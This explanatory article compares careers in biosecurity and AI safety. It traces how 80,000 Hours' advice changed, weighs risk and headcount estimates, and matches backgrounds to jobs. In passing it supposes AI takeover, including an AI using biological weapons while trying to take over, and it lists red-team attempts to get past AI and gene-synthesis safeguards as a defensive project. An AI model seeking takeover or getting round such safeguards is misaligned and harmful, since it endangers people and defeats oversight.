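# Choosing between a career in biosecurity and a career in AI safety

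## What is the choice, and how has the advice changed since 2022?

People in biosecurity and AI safety try to prevent global catastrophes. Biosecurity is the work of preventing, detecting and withstanding dangerous outbreaks, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. AI safety is the work of stopping advanced artificial intelligence from doing catastrophic harm. Both fields recruit from a fairly small pool of people who choose a job largely by how much good it might do. The best-known advice to them has put AI first since 2016, and it became much more insistent after 2022. By 2026 the same advisers were also telling founders and managers that biosecurity had the greater shortage of people with their skills.

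### The two fields and their advisers

Biosecurity means managing risks from viruses, bacteria and toxins, and most people in the field deal with ordinary outbreaks. A much smaller group works on catastrophic biosecurity, which focuses on pandemics bad enough to threaten civilisation. Most of those would be engineered, because evolution does not select viruses for maximum harm, whereas a malicious person might. Jobs in this area include checking the genetic material in sewage for signs of a new pathogen, designing cheaper respirators, and persuading governments to stockpile masks. *Pandemic prevention and biosecurity*, by the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, also suggests founding a company to manufacture protective equipment before anyone needs it.

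AI safety is younger than biosecurity, and its practitioners agree less about what to do. Technical researchers look for ways to make AI systems follow their developers' intentions and to detect when they don't. Policy staff work on laws and standards. Security specialists protect AI models from theft. There is also a lot of supporting work, such as grantmaking and fieldbuilding. 80,000 Hours, in its *Narrations* series, describes fieldbuilding as recruiting, training and connecting the people who do the other work.

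80,000 Hours, named after the rough length of a working life, offers a website, a podcast, a job board and free one-to-one advice. It belongs to effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) counted about 1,400 advising calls and 5,000 job listings a year. It also reported that 59% of respondents to the 2024 EA Survey said it was important in getting them involved in EA, a larger share than named anything else. Much of the argument about its advice takes place on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, where staff and critics answer each other in the comments.

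### How a cause area becomes a career decision

Advisers call a broad problem such as pandemics or AI risk a cause area, and they compare cause areas on scale, neglectedness and tractability. Scale is how large the problem is. Many people in this debate are longtermists, who give great moral weight to how the far future goes, so for them scale mostly means existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Neglectedness is how few resources the problem gets for its size. Tractability, or solvability, is how much progress extra work would bring. In one revision of its method, 80,000 Hours redefined it as the share of a problem that doubling its resources would solve. A doubling might remove 10% to 100% of the damage where progress is easy, and perhaps 1% where it is slow.

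The definitions fit together as a multiplication:

*good done by one more person ≈ value of solving the whole problem × share solved by a doubling × proportional increase in effort from one person*

Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 people work on one problem and 1,000 on another, and that doubling the effort on either would solve a tenth of it. One more person raises the effort on the crowded problem by 0.01% and solves roughly 0.001% of it, while the same person would solve roughly 0.01% of the neglected one. The crowded problem would have to be ten times larger for one more person to do as much good there.

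The considerations above apply to an average newcomer. Personal fit is a further multiplier. It measures how well a particular person is likely to do in a given kind of work compared with others who might do it. Comparative advantage also depends on what the rest of the community can already supply, so a good programmer might still be most useful as a manager if programmers are plentiful and managers are not.

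The choice therefore depends heavily on how much more good an average person can do in one field than in the other. If work on AI does twice as much good per person as work on pandemics, personal fit can easily reverse the ranking, but if it does a thousand times as much, fit hardly matters. Most of the disagreement described below is about which of these cases is closer to the truth.

### The comparison before 2022

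Claire Zabel made an early public comparison of the two fields in *Biosecurity as an EA Cause Area* (2017). She worked at the Open Philanthropy Project, which is now called Coefficient Giving and is the largest philanthropic funder of both. She judged biology the smaller threat to the long-run future. She also saw less to gain from biosecurity, where the best outcome is that nothing happens, than from AI, which might bring enormous benefits if designed well. She expected most of the biological danger to come from people with bad intentions, and she thought that millions might eventually have the means to do something destructive, while a few laboratories held most of the capability in AI. One advantage of biosecurity was that defenders can develop countermeasures to a pathogen without anyone else's cooperation.

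She still recommended biosecurity to longtermists suited to policy or biomedical science, provided they could accept doing a lot of work without sharing it widely. Few effective altruists worked in the field, funding had been short for years, and she thought progress there came more from gathering and analysing information than from pure insight.

By then, 80,000 Hours had published its own ranking, with AI at the top. According to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, the 2016 analysis rated AI over a thousand times as promising as health in developing countries. Pandemics were never that far behind AI, and a version of the list reprinted in Small Wars Journal (2026) includes both advanced AI and catastrophic pandemics among the organisation's top issues since 2016.

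In 2020, 80,000 Hours published its fullest case for working on biological risks, *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, by Gregory Lewis, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Lewis guessed that a biological event starts to threaten civilisation when it kills around 10% of humanity. That threshold rules out COVID-19 and antibiotic resistance, even in a model where resistance kills 100 million people over 35 years. He called his evidence equivocal, and the estimates of extinction risk he collected differ by more than a hundredfold. A 2008 survey gave a median 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100, while the models he cited from Millett and Snyder-Beattie put biological extinction risk at no more than 0.014% a century.

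Lewis was clearer that AI safety was more neglected. The US government alone planned to spend about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019. Lewis discounted world spending because little of it addressed the worst cases, and still estimated roughly $1 billion a year, compared with tens of millions for AI safety. He argued that biosecurity could have too little of the right work in absolute terms and still be far better resourced than AI safety.

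Even in 2022, some people were moving toward biosecurity. Jeff Kaufman, who had spent his career working with large amounts of data and donating much of his pay, recalls someone from 80,000 Hours telling him that year that biosecurity now had projects for a person with his background. He went on to work on pandemic detection at SecureBio.

### The case for sending nearly everyone to AI

At about the same time, people were arguing much more bluntly on the EA Forum that almost every longtermist who puts impact first should work on AI, including most of those trained in biology.

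The argument for AI safety starts from the longtermist goal that humanity survive and that good things multiply afterwards. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, might destroy humanity, might leave it alone while pursuing other aims, or might help it flourish on a scale that nothing else could match. On this view, almost every long-term outcome depends on AI. The argument also holds that pandemics are a smaller risk. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* put the risk from AI at about three times the risk from engineered pandemics, and supporters of the argument think even that greatly overstates the relative risk from pandemics. They argue that a pathogen would have to kill nearly everyone, since perhaps a thousand survivors could repopulate the world, and that routine genetic sequencing should expose a virus that spreads silently.

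The remaining objection is that some people may not be suited to AI safety work. The reply is that almost everyone could find a suitable role, because the field needs project managers, coaches, communicators, fundraisers, politicians and novelists as well as programmers, and can also use people who study evolution.

This last step is the weakest. A virologist who could find a job in AI safety may still do more good in virology, because she could be easy to replace as a project manager but nearly irreplaceable as a virologist. The argument works only if AI safety is so much more pressing than biosecurity that personal fit stops mattering, so it depends entirely on the claim that biological extinction risk is close to nil.

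One reason to doubt that claim is that a catastrophe could ruin the future without killing everyone. If civilisation had a one-in-ten chance of never recovering from a collapse, the collapse would count for a tenth as much as extinction, and collapses are presumably much more likely. Supporters of the claim answer that the chance of never recovering is much lower. They may be right, but nobody has good evidence either way. Supporters also ask doubters to describe a plausible way for a pandemic to cause extinction. Specialists tend to refuse because publishing a convincing description would be dangerous, so the shortage of public scenarios is poor evidence that none exist.

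A simpler problem with the argument is that people who die in a pandemic in 2029 would not benefit from a well-designed AI in 2035, and a world damaged and frightened by a pandemic might build AI more recklessly. Preventing pandemics is therefore one way of affecting how AI turns out. A more modest version of the argument still holds, which is that longtermists should know how their work bears on the arrival of advanced AI and should seriously consider working more directly on it.

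### March 2025

80,000 Hours announced on the forum in March 2025 that it would put its proactive effort into helping people prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. The announcement changed how its staff would spend their time but not its ranking, in which AI was already first.

They gave three reasons. They thought AGI was plausible by 2030, much sooner than most of them would have predicted five years earlier. They thought there was limited time to influence it before governments and companies settled the laws and norms. And they believed their organisation could bring more people into the work in that time. They called the decision a bet, and acknowledged that people who had different expectations about AI might reasonably reject it.

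The organisation would do "little to no investigation" into careers outside AI, including biosecurity, and publish very little new material on them. It would also feature its existing material on other subjects less. The job board would keep listing jobs outside AI but set a higher bar for them. The announcement suggested that someone else might start a careers service for biosecurity and nuclear security.

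The 80,000 Hours staff promised to keep advising people about biosecurity in a world with very powerful AI. They said they would choose topics by how much the work helped AI go better, whether or not it looked like AI work. They allowed exceptions, such as their recent material on mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognise. They also said they still did not think that everyone trying to do the most good should work on AI. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, which repeated the announcement on the 80,000 Hours site in April, kept that sentence.

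Commenters mostly accepted that the organisation was free to do this, but they worried about who would now bring people into other fields. A forum user called Rocky argued that newer and smaller projects could not soon replace thirteen years of refined advice, search rankings and trust. Rocky wanted the organisation to put its AI work under a new name and keep a lean version of the old service running. The objection also holds for someone who shares the organisation's view of AI, because if transformative AI is five years away, the world needs biosecurity experts doing their best work now, whether or not they think of it as AI work. Others objected that the lack of warning gave rival advice services no time to prepare. Another commenter, untanglerfish, asked the organisation to commit publicly to returning to its broader focus if, say, AI investment fell below a stated level or models missed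 a stated benchmark by 2030.

A staff member replied to Rocky that a separate AI website was still possible, but that it was harder to decide what to do with their existing staff and site. The site did not convey how urgent they thought AI was, and they wanted to be honest about that. They agreed that work on biological and nuclear risks was still really important, and said that readers who doubted the case for AI could still use the old articles and the general career guide. The staff member conceded that narrowing the focus might lose them part of their traditional audience, but said that staying broad would mean missing other audiences and misrepresenting their own views.

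The point about honesty is good, but the reply helps newcomers less, because they cannot look up an old article on biosecurity until they know the field exists. The survey figure of 59% suggests how many people had learned such things from 80,000 Hours. The organisation said it would look for signs that the plan was failing, but it did not name a threshold like the one untanglerfish wanted.

### Where 80,000 Hours stands in late 2026

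The strategy statement of May 2026 is, if anything, firmer. 80,000 Hours (2026) describes the existential-scale problems that advanced AI could create as the most pressing in the world "by a considerable margin". The gap looks smaller in *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, which the organisation updated the same month. There it guesses that pandemics are "somewhat less pressing" than AI, but "probably not massively" so.

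The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because the strategy counts pandemics that someone causes with AI's help as AI problems. That boundary is still odd, since a stockpile of respirators protects people equally well whether or not the attacker had help from a chatbot.

The gap is smaller because each field has some advantages over the other. 80,000 Hours thinks AI is more likely to cause an existential catastrophe and that AI safety is still more neglected, though less so since interest in it began to grow quickly in 2023. The science behind biosecurity is better established, and experts agree on more measures that would help. The threat it addresses is also less speculative, since pandemics have already killed tens of millions of people. In November 2026, the 80,000 Hours website menu listed engineered pandemics third among the core problems, after loss of control over AI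 and extreme concentration of power.

The career advice changed more than the ranking did. 80,000 Hours first published its review of biosecurity careers in October 2021, updated it in April 2023, and released a rewritten version, credited to Aaron Gertler and Gregory Lewis, in May 2026. The older version, *Biorisk research, strategy, and policy*, reads like advice to a future academic or official. It divides the field into policy and technical careers, and asks readers whether they might get a PhD place at a top-30 school. It also recommends "T-shaped" expertise, meaning broad familiarity with the field and depth in one part of it. It mentions founding an organisation mainly as an example of a risky path.

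The new version gives entrepreneurs and operations staff their own category and lists "practical builders" first among the people who might fit. The PhD question now applies only to scientists, and T-shaped expertise has moved to a footnote. 80,000 Hours argues that biosecurity has a greater shortage of founders and operators than AI safety does. It says much of the remaining work is manufacturing and deploying things that experts already expect to work, in a slow and heavily regulated sector where an energetic manager can save weeks. The argument is based on the nature of the two fields, and the review gives no hiring figures.

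The new review also says outright that biosecurity is a strong option for people with no interest in AI, which is quite different in tone from March 2025. But both versions rank biological risk below AI in almost the same words, saying that biology is less likely to be truly existential and that AI is more likely to shape the long-term future. Both add that biosecurity may still be the best choice for someone with a comparative advantage there. The old version gave a background in medicine as an example of such an advantage, while the new one gives biology, physical engineering or entrepreneurship.

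## Which field gains more from one more person?

In *Ajeya's Quick takes*, Ajeya Cotra (2025) makes one of the clearest arguments for moving people from AI safety into biosecurity, even though she puts existential risk at about 20–30% from AI and 1–3% from biology. She bet that a number of generalists in AI safety and policy should switch, meaning people who are good at operations, analysis, writing and getting things done. She posted this on the EA Forum in October 2025, while working at what is now Coefficient Giving.

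Her reasons were that biosecurity seemed much more neglected and had plenty of fairly straightforward work that could remove a large part of the problem, such as detecting pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment and developing ways to sterilise air and surfaces. She thought such work was much harder to find in AI, especially outside technical research, where people often struggle to tell whether they are helping at all. Her claim was only about the next people to move, given how many already work in each field. She added that biology was not her area and that she had not thought deeply about the question. Julian Hazell seconded the advice in *JulianHazell's Quick takes*, with the same caveat.

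Tyler John argues along similar lines in *AIxBio looks pretty bad*. (AIxBio means the risks and defences that arise where AI and biology overlap.) People at the frontier of biosecurity tell him that they have a clear plan and funding but lack entrepreneurial people who can run a large project on their own. He thinks AI safety has a greater shortage of specialists in machine learning, communications and diplomacy, and he suspects that the status of AI work draws people away from biology. He recommends only that the next three to five entrepreneurial people who are undecided between the fields choose biosecurity.

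John concedes that the case that misaligned AI could cause extinction is more compelling, but says few people he talks to care only about extinction. This affects the comparison because a pandemic that killed a billion people but left civilisation standing would barely count towards Cotra's percentages.

One commenter on Cotra's post objected that the percentages also leave out how AI might affect the quality of the future, and the amount of suffering in it, if humanity survives. Cotra replied that anyone who is moved by this, and suited to working on it, has a much stronger reason than most to stay in AI. But she added that most generalists in the field work on AI takeover or ordinary misuse, which she thought was directly comparable with preventing pandemics. Her reply seems right about what people currently do, but it is a weaker answer to someone who accepts the objection and could change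 what they work on.

Another commenter said there was little evidence that biology posed an existential risk, and that the few scenarios anyone would describe were implausible. Someone replied with mirror bacteria as a concrete example.

### How much to trust the risk estimates

Cotra said she was largely deferring on the biological figure to a colleague, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs the funder's biosecurity programme. In an interview 80,000 Hours recorded in August 2025, he put the chance of a biological catastrophe that threatens human survival at 1–3% within our lifetimes. The two figures are therefore one person's estimate, which is at least seventy times the 0.014% a century that he and Piers Millett once gave as an upper figure for extinction.

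Snyder-Beattie's 1–3% estimate may include some AI takeovers, although Cotra guessed that it didn't. In *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part I*, he writes that he now thinks biological threats are unlikely to cause extinction directly. He expects most of the existential risk to come indirectly, for example from a virus that kills too many people for industrial civilisation to recover, or from an AI that uses biological weapons while trying to take over. If his estimate includes AI takeovers, Cotra's comparison counts some of the same risk twice.

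80,000 Hours prefers the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which subject experts and experienced forecasters estimated the chances of extreme events. The ranges below run between the median answers of the two groups:

| Biological event | Estimated chance |
|---|---|
| Engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of people by 2100 | 4–10% |
| Catastrophe kills at least 10% of people by 2100 | about 1–3% |
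| Human extinction | 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 100 |

Cotra's range for existential risk matches the tournament's range for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. Existential risk is broader than extinction, but to get from the tournament's figure to Cotra's, you would have to think that most such catastrophes end in permanent ruin. The tournament's figure is also doubtful, because nobody has shown that people can forecast decades ahead, and the organisers chose experts who already worked on catastrophic risks, which probably pushed their answers up.

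The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the usual estimates of existential biological risk are too high. In *Exaggerating the risks part 13*, he says leading effective altruists put that risk at 1.0–3.3% by 2100, and argues that they have not overcome the reasons many biosecurity and public health experts have for doubt.

None of this settles how the two risks compare, because Cotra's estimate for AI is also a personal judgement. It would be unfair to replace only her biological estimate with a sceptic's. Toby Ord's estimates, for example, imply that AI is only about three times as dangerous as engineered pandemics, while the midpoints of Cotra's ranges imply that it is twelve and a half times as dangerous as biology.

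### Which field is more neglected?

80,000 Hours calls AI safety the more neglected field, and Cotra says the opposite, because they are counting different things. 80,000 Hours compares AI safety with the whole of biosecurity. By its figures, US biodefence spending grew from $17 billion in 2019 to $27 billion in 2026. This count is much broader than the one behind the $3 billion figure Gregory Lewis used for biosecurity in 2019. A 2024 estimate put world spending on preventing and containing outbreaks at around $130 billion. Some of this money is at risk. *Reasons to be pessimistic and optimistic on the future of biosecurity* lists the cuts in the 2026 US budget proposal, including $361 million from BARDA, the agency that funds the development of vaccines and drugs against biological threats.

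Cotra is counting only catastrophic biosecurity. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, a guide for donors, estimates that less than 2% of government spending on health security is relevant to the worst cases. *If you're agentic, work in biosecurity*, written by a staff member at the Centre for Effective Altruism in a personal capacity, gives a count of around 160 full-time specialists, which came from a member of Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team. In August 2025, Snyder-Beattie put the number at fewer than 100. He said that about three people worked full-time on the respirator project he considered one of the most important in the world, and that nobody worked full-time on how to distribute the chemical vapours that might disinfect indoor air.

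The right count of people in the field depends on the job. Someone joining a large vaccine programme adds to a field of many thousands, while someone planning a stockpile of respirators for power-station workers may have only a handful of colleagues worldwide. The narrow count is better for the jobs Cotra had in mind.

*Safety Research & Resources*, an online reference page, puts the AI safety workforce at about 1,100 full-time equivalents in 2025, with roughly 600 in technical work and 500 in governance and policy. It estimates growth of 25% a year, which would bring the total to over 1,400 by the end of 2026. Training programmes expected 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to finish in 2026, though many will compete for the same jobs.

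The figure of 1,100 is a rough estimate, which its compiler based on staff numbers estimated from organisations' websites. Critics replied that it missed many researchers in universities and companies who do AI safety work without calling it that. The same reference page cites a wider estimate by 80,000 Hours of "several thousand people" working on major AI risks.

Money has moved even faster than staff. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives these commitments:

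| Field | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety (technical work, security and fieldbuilding) | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion expected for the full year |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | over $150 million by about September |

The 2026 figures cover different periods, so the 2025 ratio of a little over five to one is more reliable. Still, the funder gave $160 million in 2026 to a new alignment organisation called Resolution, and that one grant was about as large as everything it had committed to biosecurity that year. When Lewis compared the fields in 2020, AI safety had only tens of millions of dollars a year. A single funder now expects to give it over $1 billion, so the claim that AI safety is more neglected is much weaker than it was in 2020.

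More money is likely in both fields. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, published in spring 2026, Bret Taylor said the foundation expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year as a start on a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and "AI resilience". The resilience programme includes both biosecurity and the safety of AI models, but Taylor did not say how much each would get. Coefficient Giving is also preparing for a possible wave of new donors, whom it does not name, and says the amount and timing are unclear.

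If this money arrives, people will probably be scarcer than money. Coefficient Giving already sees more promising projects in both fields than people to work on them. That is a reason to compare the fields by headcount.

### A worked comparison

The calculation needs an assumption about how fast returns diminish. A common one is that they are logarithmic, so that each doubling of a field removes the same share of its risk. Growing from 100 people to 200 then achieves as much as growing from 1,000 to 2,000. Suppose also that the two fields are equally tractable, with a doubling of either removing a tenth of its risk. At the midpoints of Cotra's ranges, and with 1,100 and 160 people, one more person achieves roughly this:

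*AI safety: 25% × 0.1 ÷ 1,100 ≈ 0.0023 percentage points of risk removed*

*Biosecurity: 2% × 0.1 ÷ 160 ≈ 0.0013 percentage points of risk removed*

AI safety comes out ahead by about 1.8 to 1. The tenth cancels out of the ratio, so with equal tractability only risk divided by headcount matters. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| 20% risk from AI, 3% from biology | roughly equal |
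| 30% risk from AI, 1% from biology | AI safety ahead, 4.4 to 1 |
| AI three times as risky as biology (Ord's ratio) | biosecurity ahead, 2.3 to 1 |
| 100 people in biosecurity | AI safety ahead, 1.1 to 1 |
| 2,000 people in AI safety | equal |
| 3,000 people in AI safety | biosecurity ahead, 1.5 to 1 |
| A doubling removes three times the share of risk in biosecurity | biosecurity ahead, 1.7 to 1 |

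The 3,000 row needs care because a count that includes AI researchers at universities and companies should also include the virologists and health officials whose ordinary work happens to help against the worst pandemics, and nobody has counted them. But even without a broader count, AI safety could grow to 2,000 people within a few years. One more person would then add as much to biosecurity as to AI safety, unless biosecurity had grown too.

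All these ratios are small enough for personal fit to reverse them. But if the risk of biological extinction is 1 in 50,000, the lower end of the forecasting tournament's range, and the AI risk is still 25%, AI safety would lead by about 1,800 to 1. In that case, almost nobody with a longtermist outlook should choose biosecurity.

### How much the known defences could achieve

At Cotra's midpoint estimates, biosecurity has to be 1.8 times as tractable as AI safety to rank equally with it, and 4.4 times as tractable in the case most favourable to AI safety. She did not assume that the two fields are equally tractable.

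There is some evidence that biosecurity is more tractable than AI safety. Founders Pledge says that donors understand the biological problem better than the AI one and can already see many projects to fund. In *Concrete Biosecurity Projects (some of which could be big)*, Snyder-Beattie and Alley thought that most of the projects they listed could each cut catastrophic biological risk by more than about 1% of its current level. If a team of ten did that, each member would achieve 1.6 times what the worked example assumes, which would nearly cancel AI's lead. Even so, Snyder-Beattie and Alley did not necessarily want biosecurity to take a larger share of longtermist effort at that point.

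Mirror bacteria are a more concrete case. Snyder-Beattie had estimated a 1–2% chance that they would cause extinction. He thinks scientists, including most of those who had hoped to make the bacteria, have since cut that risk by a factor of two to four by agreeing not to make them. If he is right, a small group reduced extinction risk by at least half a percentage point, which is a very large effect for so few people. But the next recruit cannot expect to find another problem where the main people involved are so willing to stop.

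The largest claims are about defences that should work against any pathogen. In *The four pillars*, Snyder-Beattie bases his plan on the fact that a pathogen has to enter the body to do harm, and that the lungs are the hardest route to block. Essential workers would wear reusable respirators that filter out 99% of particles. If infected and healthy people both wore respirators that filtered breath in both directions, only 0.01% of particles would get through from one to the other. Filters, ultraviolet light or disinfecting vapours would protect buildings, and routine genetic sequencing would catch a virus that spreads without symptoms. These measures would keep society running while scientists developed drugs and vaccines, the fourth pillar. He thinks the first three pillars might be achievable by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion, including under $500 million for 30 million respirators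 in the United States.

*If you're agentic, work in biosecurity* says that protective equipment, hardened buildings, detection and medical countermeasures could reduce the risk by almost 95%. The figure probably comes from a misreading of *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part I*, which attributes more than 95% of the risk to attacks on human bodies, as opposed to crops or the wider environment. Physical defences target that share, but wouldn't necessarily remove all of it. Snyder-Beattie believes that deploying them everywhere would deal with the vast majority of the risk. In the 80,000 Hours interview, though, his host Rob Wiblin put the team's claim at a reduction of "at least half, possibly a whole bunch more".

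Even the estimate of half is a forecast about equipment that nobody has tried at scale. Snyder-Beattie said that he had not yet worn a respirator for a full working week, and that human error could defeat the plan. The forecast also assumes that no other disaster accompanies the attack. A nuclear war, or an AI that used cyberattacks and drones as well as pathogens, could destroy the power and supply lines that the plan relies on. Mirror bacteria in soil and dust would be harder to keep out than an airborne virus that spreads between people, and Snyder-Beattie calls turning ordinary homes into clean rooms with household materials "speculative".

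Prevention might help too. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, experts predicted that two measures together would bring epidemic risk close to its level before AI raised it. Governments would require leading AI models to be proprietary and protected against misuse, and would require companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders. John doubts that controls like these will hold, because freely downloadable models are only a few months behind the leading ones.

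Many of the people making the case for biosecurity are also recruiting for it. Cotra used her post to invite readers to apply to work with her colleague Snyder-Beattie, who gave his interview partly to fill jobs. When Wiblin asked whether he might be biased towards drawing people into his own area, Snyder-Beattie answered "Possibly." His team also produced the count of 160 people. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, and Cotra and Snyder-Beattie's employer gives far more to AI safety than to biosecurity. But the estimates of risk, headcount and tractability that favour switching come largely from one small group, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent sources would be.

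If the group is right and $1 billion would halve a 2% risk, that money would remove one percentage point of risk. Coefficient Giving expects to commit about the same amount to AI safety in 2026, and that money would have to lower a 25% risk to 24% to do as well. Someone who finds that easy to believe should probably stay in AI safety. Cotra's argument will appeal more to people who have worked in AI policy for a few years and can't say whether the risk has changed.

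The advantage of switching to biosecurity would also run out quickly, because the field is so small. At the same midpoints, it would be gone after about 84 people had moved from AI safety if biosecurity were three times as tractable, and after 14 if it were only twice as tractable.

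## Which backgrounds suit which field?

If only the next few dozen people to move would gain much by choosing biosecurity, their backgrounds matter. Matching biologists to biosecurity and programmers to AI safety is a poor rule, because much of the biosecurity work that nobody is doing needs engineers, managers and people with experience of bulk purchasing. AI safety organisations, meanwhile, struggle to hire operations managers as well as senior researchers.

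### The jobs biosecurity can't fill

Chris Bakerlee, of Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team, has sketched ten projects that need someone to run them. *Why we're launching the Frontier Biodefense Fellowship*, which introduces a 2026 training programme, cites them as a reason to recruit "strong operators" alongside researchers. The targets below are Bakerlee's, and the backgrounds are inferred from the work involved.

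| Project | Target | Who might suit it |
|---|---|---|
| Respirator stockpiles outside the US | Six months' supply for critical workers in three countries by the end of 2027 | Procurement, logistics and policy people |
| Regular attempts to get past the safeguards of gene-synthesis and AI companies | A permanent team by mid-2027 | Security specialists, biologists |
| Demonstrations of how AI could help an attacker | Briefings for US officials and at least five other governments | Biologists who communicate well |
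| Laws against making mirror bacteria | Binding limits in every capable country by the end of 2028 | Lawyers, policy specialists |
| Instructions for turning a bedroom into a clean room | A thousandfold cut in airborne particles for a week | Mechanical engineers |
| Home-made respirators | The same cut for four hours, using common household items | Materials engineers |
| Particle sensors | Under $1 each, or ready for rapid mass production | Electronics and manufacturing people |
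| Larger food stockpiles | 25% more in three industrial economies | Supply-chain and policy people |
| Public awareness | Three journalists covering the subject full-time | Journalists |
| Finding leaders for projects like these | Someone in charge of each by the end of 2026 | Recruiters |

Only the safeguard tests and the demonstrations clearly need a biologist on the team. Some of the engineering is far from finished. Rough trials with tape and towels have cut levels of the hardest-to-filter particles about thirtyfold, but untrained households would have to do much better.

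Few of these projects are existing jobs that people can apply for. Someone has to work out what the job is, raise money for it and hire people, although Bakerlee's team is keen to provide funding and introductions.

The career review by 80,000 Hours lists similar skills, including sales to large organisations, recruiting, manufacturing, and mechanical and chemical engineering. It argues that biosecurity lacks builders more than AI safety does, largely because biosecurity needs physical goods. Most AI safety work consists of research, advocacy, programming and writing, whereas a stockpile of respirators needs factories and someone who can raise the capital for them. Setting up a detection system also takes practical work, because whoever installs it in dozens of cities has to deal with each city's rules on procurement and sample collection.

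The evidence for comparing biosecurity with AI safety is weaker than the evidence about biosecurity itself. In a May 2026 podcast interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, said that many of the organisations it surveys name operations as one of their biggest shortages. He was talking mainly about AI. He also said that reducing pandemic risk "mainly requires company-building and engineering-type skills". Both fields seem to be short of managers, but experience running a factory is much more useful in biosecurity.

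Biology training is still essential in parts of biosecurity. Developing vaccines and broad-spectrum drugs takes laboratory skills and a knowledge of virology. Early-warning systems need computational biologists to recognise threats in genetic data and disease modellers to decide where to collect samples. A doctorate isn't always necessary. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Cassidy Nelson and Georgia Ray, neither of whom had a PhD when their research went into the Apollo Program for Biodefense, a set of recommendations that helped shape the Biden administration's priorities.

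### What AI safety asks for

Technical AI safety suits a narrower range of backgrounds than biosecurity. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* says that people generally need a quantitative background and should probably enjoy programming. Most of the jobs are in empirical research, which means running experiments on existing AI models. Strong software engineers can apply for some of these jobs without experience in machine learning. Theoretical research has fewer openings and suits people who are very strong in mathematics.

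The guide offers two tests for would-be engineers. Google DeepMind's safety team said it would probably want to interview someone who could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours. A hiring manager at Anthropic wanted people who could fix a very serious bug in a major software library with a few weeks' work. These tests come from an older text, and AI models can now do much of that programming, so passing them is weaker evidence than it was. Demand has shifted towards experienced researchers who can choose their own questions and supervise others. Research managers are especially hard to find, and they don't have to be outstanding researchers.

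AI policy work depends more on knowing how government works and explaining technical matters to officials. People who understand both the technology and the politics are scarce. Many jobs also require living in Washington or Brussels, and some require citizenship or a security clearance. Biosecurity policy has much the same requirements, so someone with government experience can move between the fields more easily than most scientists.

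### Two moves in opposite directions

Joseph Bloom studied computational biology and statistics, worked in a protein-engineering lab, then spent two years on software and product development at a start-up that studied proteins. In 2022 he read a very pessimistic essay about AI by the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, and a few months later he used a grant to leave his job and learn new skills.

In *Joseph Bloom on choosing AI alignment over bio*, an interview with his brother, Bloom describes spending two to three months investigating both fields before going into AI. He talked to many people working in them, took courses in AI safety and deep learning, and wrote out how a catastrophic pandemic might come about so he could look for holes in his reasoning. Biosecurity was harder to try out. He took a few online courses and read papers, but it was less clear what a newcomer should do.

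Bloom chose AI because it offered more roles than he had expected, including governance and engineering jobs, and because he had concluded that biological extinction was too unlikely. He argued that the more dangerous a pathogen is, the less likely any given process is to produce it. He thought an accident would probably not produce one bad enough to cause extinction, and a deliberate attacker would face serious technical obstacles. He accepted that biology could be the better choice for someone who isn't a longtermist or who has a much stronger comparative advantage there. He later attended the MATS research fellowship, whose profile *Joseph Bloom* lists his current job as Head of Model Transparency at the UK AI Security Institute.

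Bloom's statistics and software skills carried over, so his success is not much of a guide for someone whose expertise is growing viruses. His decision also relied heavily on his own estimate of extinction risk. Someone who investigated just as carefully and reached Cotra's estimate of a 1–3% existential risk might have stayed in biology.

Jeff Kaufman looked into pandemics in 2017, decided that a software engineer could do little about them, and went back to Google to earn money to give away. *Leaving Google, Joining the Nucleic Acid Observatory* (2022) recounts how talking to friends in late March 2022 made him reconsider. One of them, who worked at 80,000 Hours, followed up by suggesting biology. Kaufman asked a grantmaker for contacts in April, and in May he worked through two reading lists and talked to three organisations. He gave Google notice on 24 May, eleven days before he decided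 which of the three to join, and started his new job on 13 June, eleven weeks after the conversations in March.

By then effective altruism had much more money, which made his donations less important, and he wanted to work in person in Boston. He had also doubted that people reducing existential risk could tell whether they were making progress, and some new biosecurity projects seemed to have solved that problem. The job was close to what he already knew. Biologists knew roughly which genetic sequences to worry about, and he wrote programs to find them in very large amounts of data.

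Kaufman learned the biology as he went, which he thinks works only if enough of the team are trained in it. He had also spent more than nine years at Google by then, so a new graduate with the same degree would probably find the move harder.

### Five backgrounds

A wet-lab biologist, who works with cells and microbes, would give up the most by moving into technical AI safety, because she would have to start again with mathematics and programming. 80,000 Hours tells experienced people that a good move seldom means retraining from scratch. But little of the work on Bakerlee's list happens in a laboratory, so she should look beyond lab jobs. She might do more good by testing whether gene-synthesis companies notice dangerous orders.

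Fit matters much less to a computational biologist's choice, because her present skills will be useful in either field. She can work on pathogen detection or move into AI, as Bloom did. She can reasonably choose based on her view of the two risks, and some jobs combine the fields.

AI safety is usually the better place for a machine-learning engineer to look first, because it has far more jobs that use their skills. Biosecurity also hires programmers, but the market is small and depends on funding. In *Software Engineering at SecureBio* (2025), Kaufman wrote that he had been turning away programmers who seemed great because he didn't know when he could hire, and then announced two openings that required no biology. He advertised two more in *SecureBio Detection is Hiring Software Engineers* (2026), at salaries between $165,000 and $220,000.

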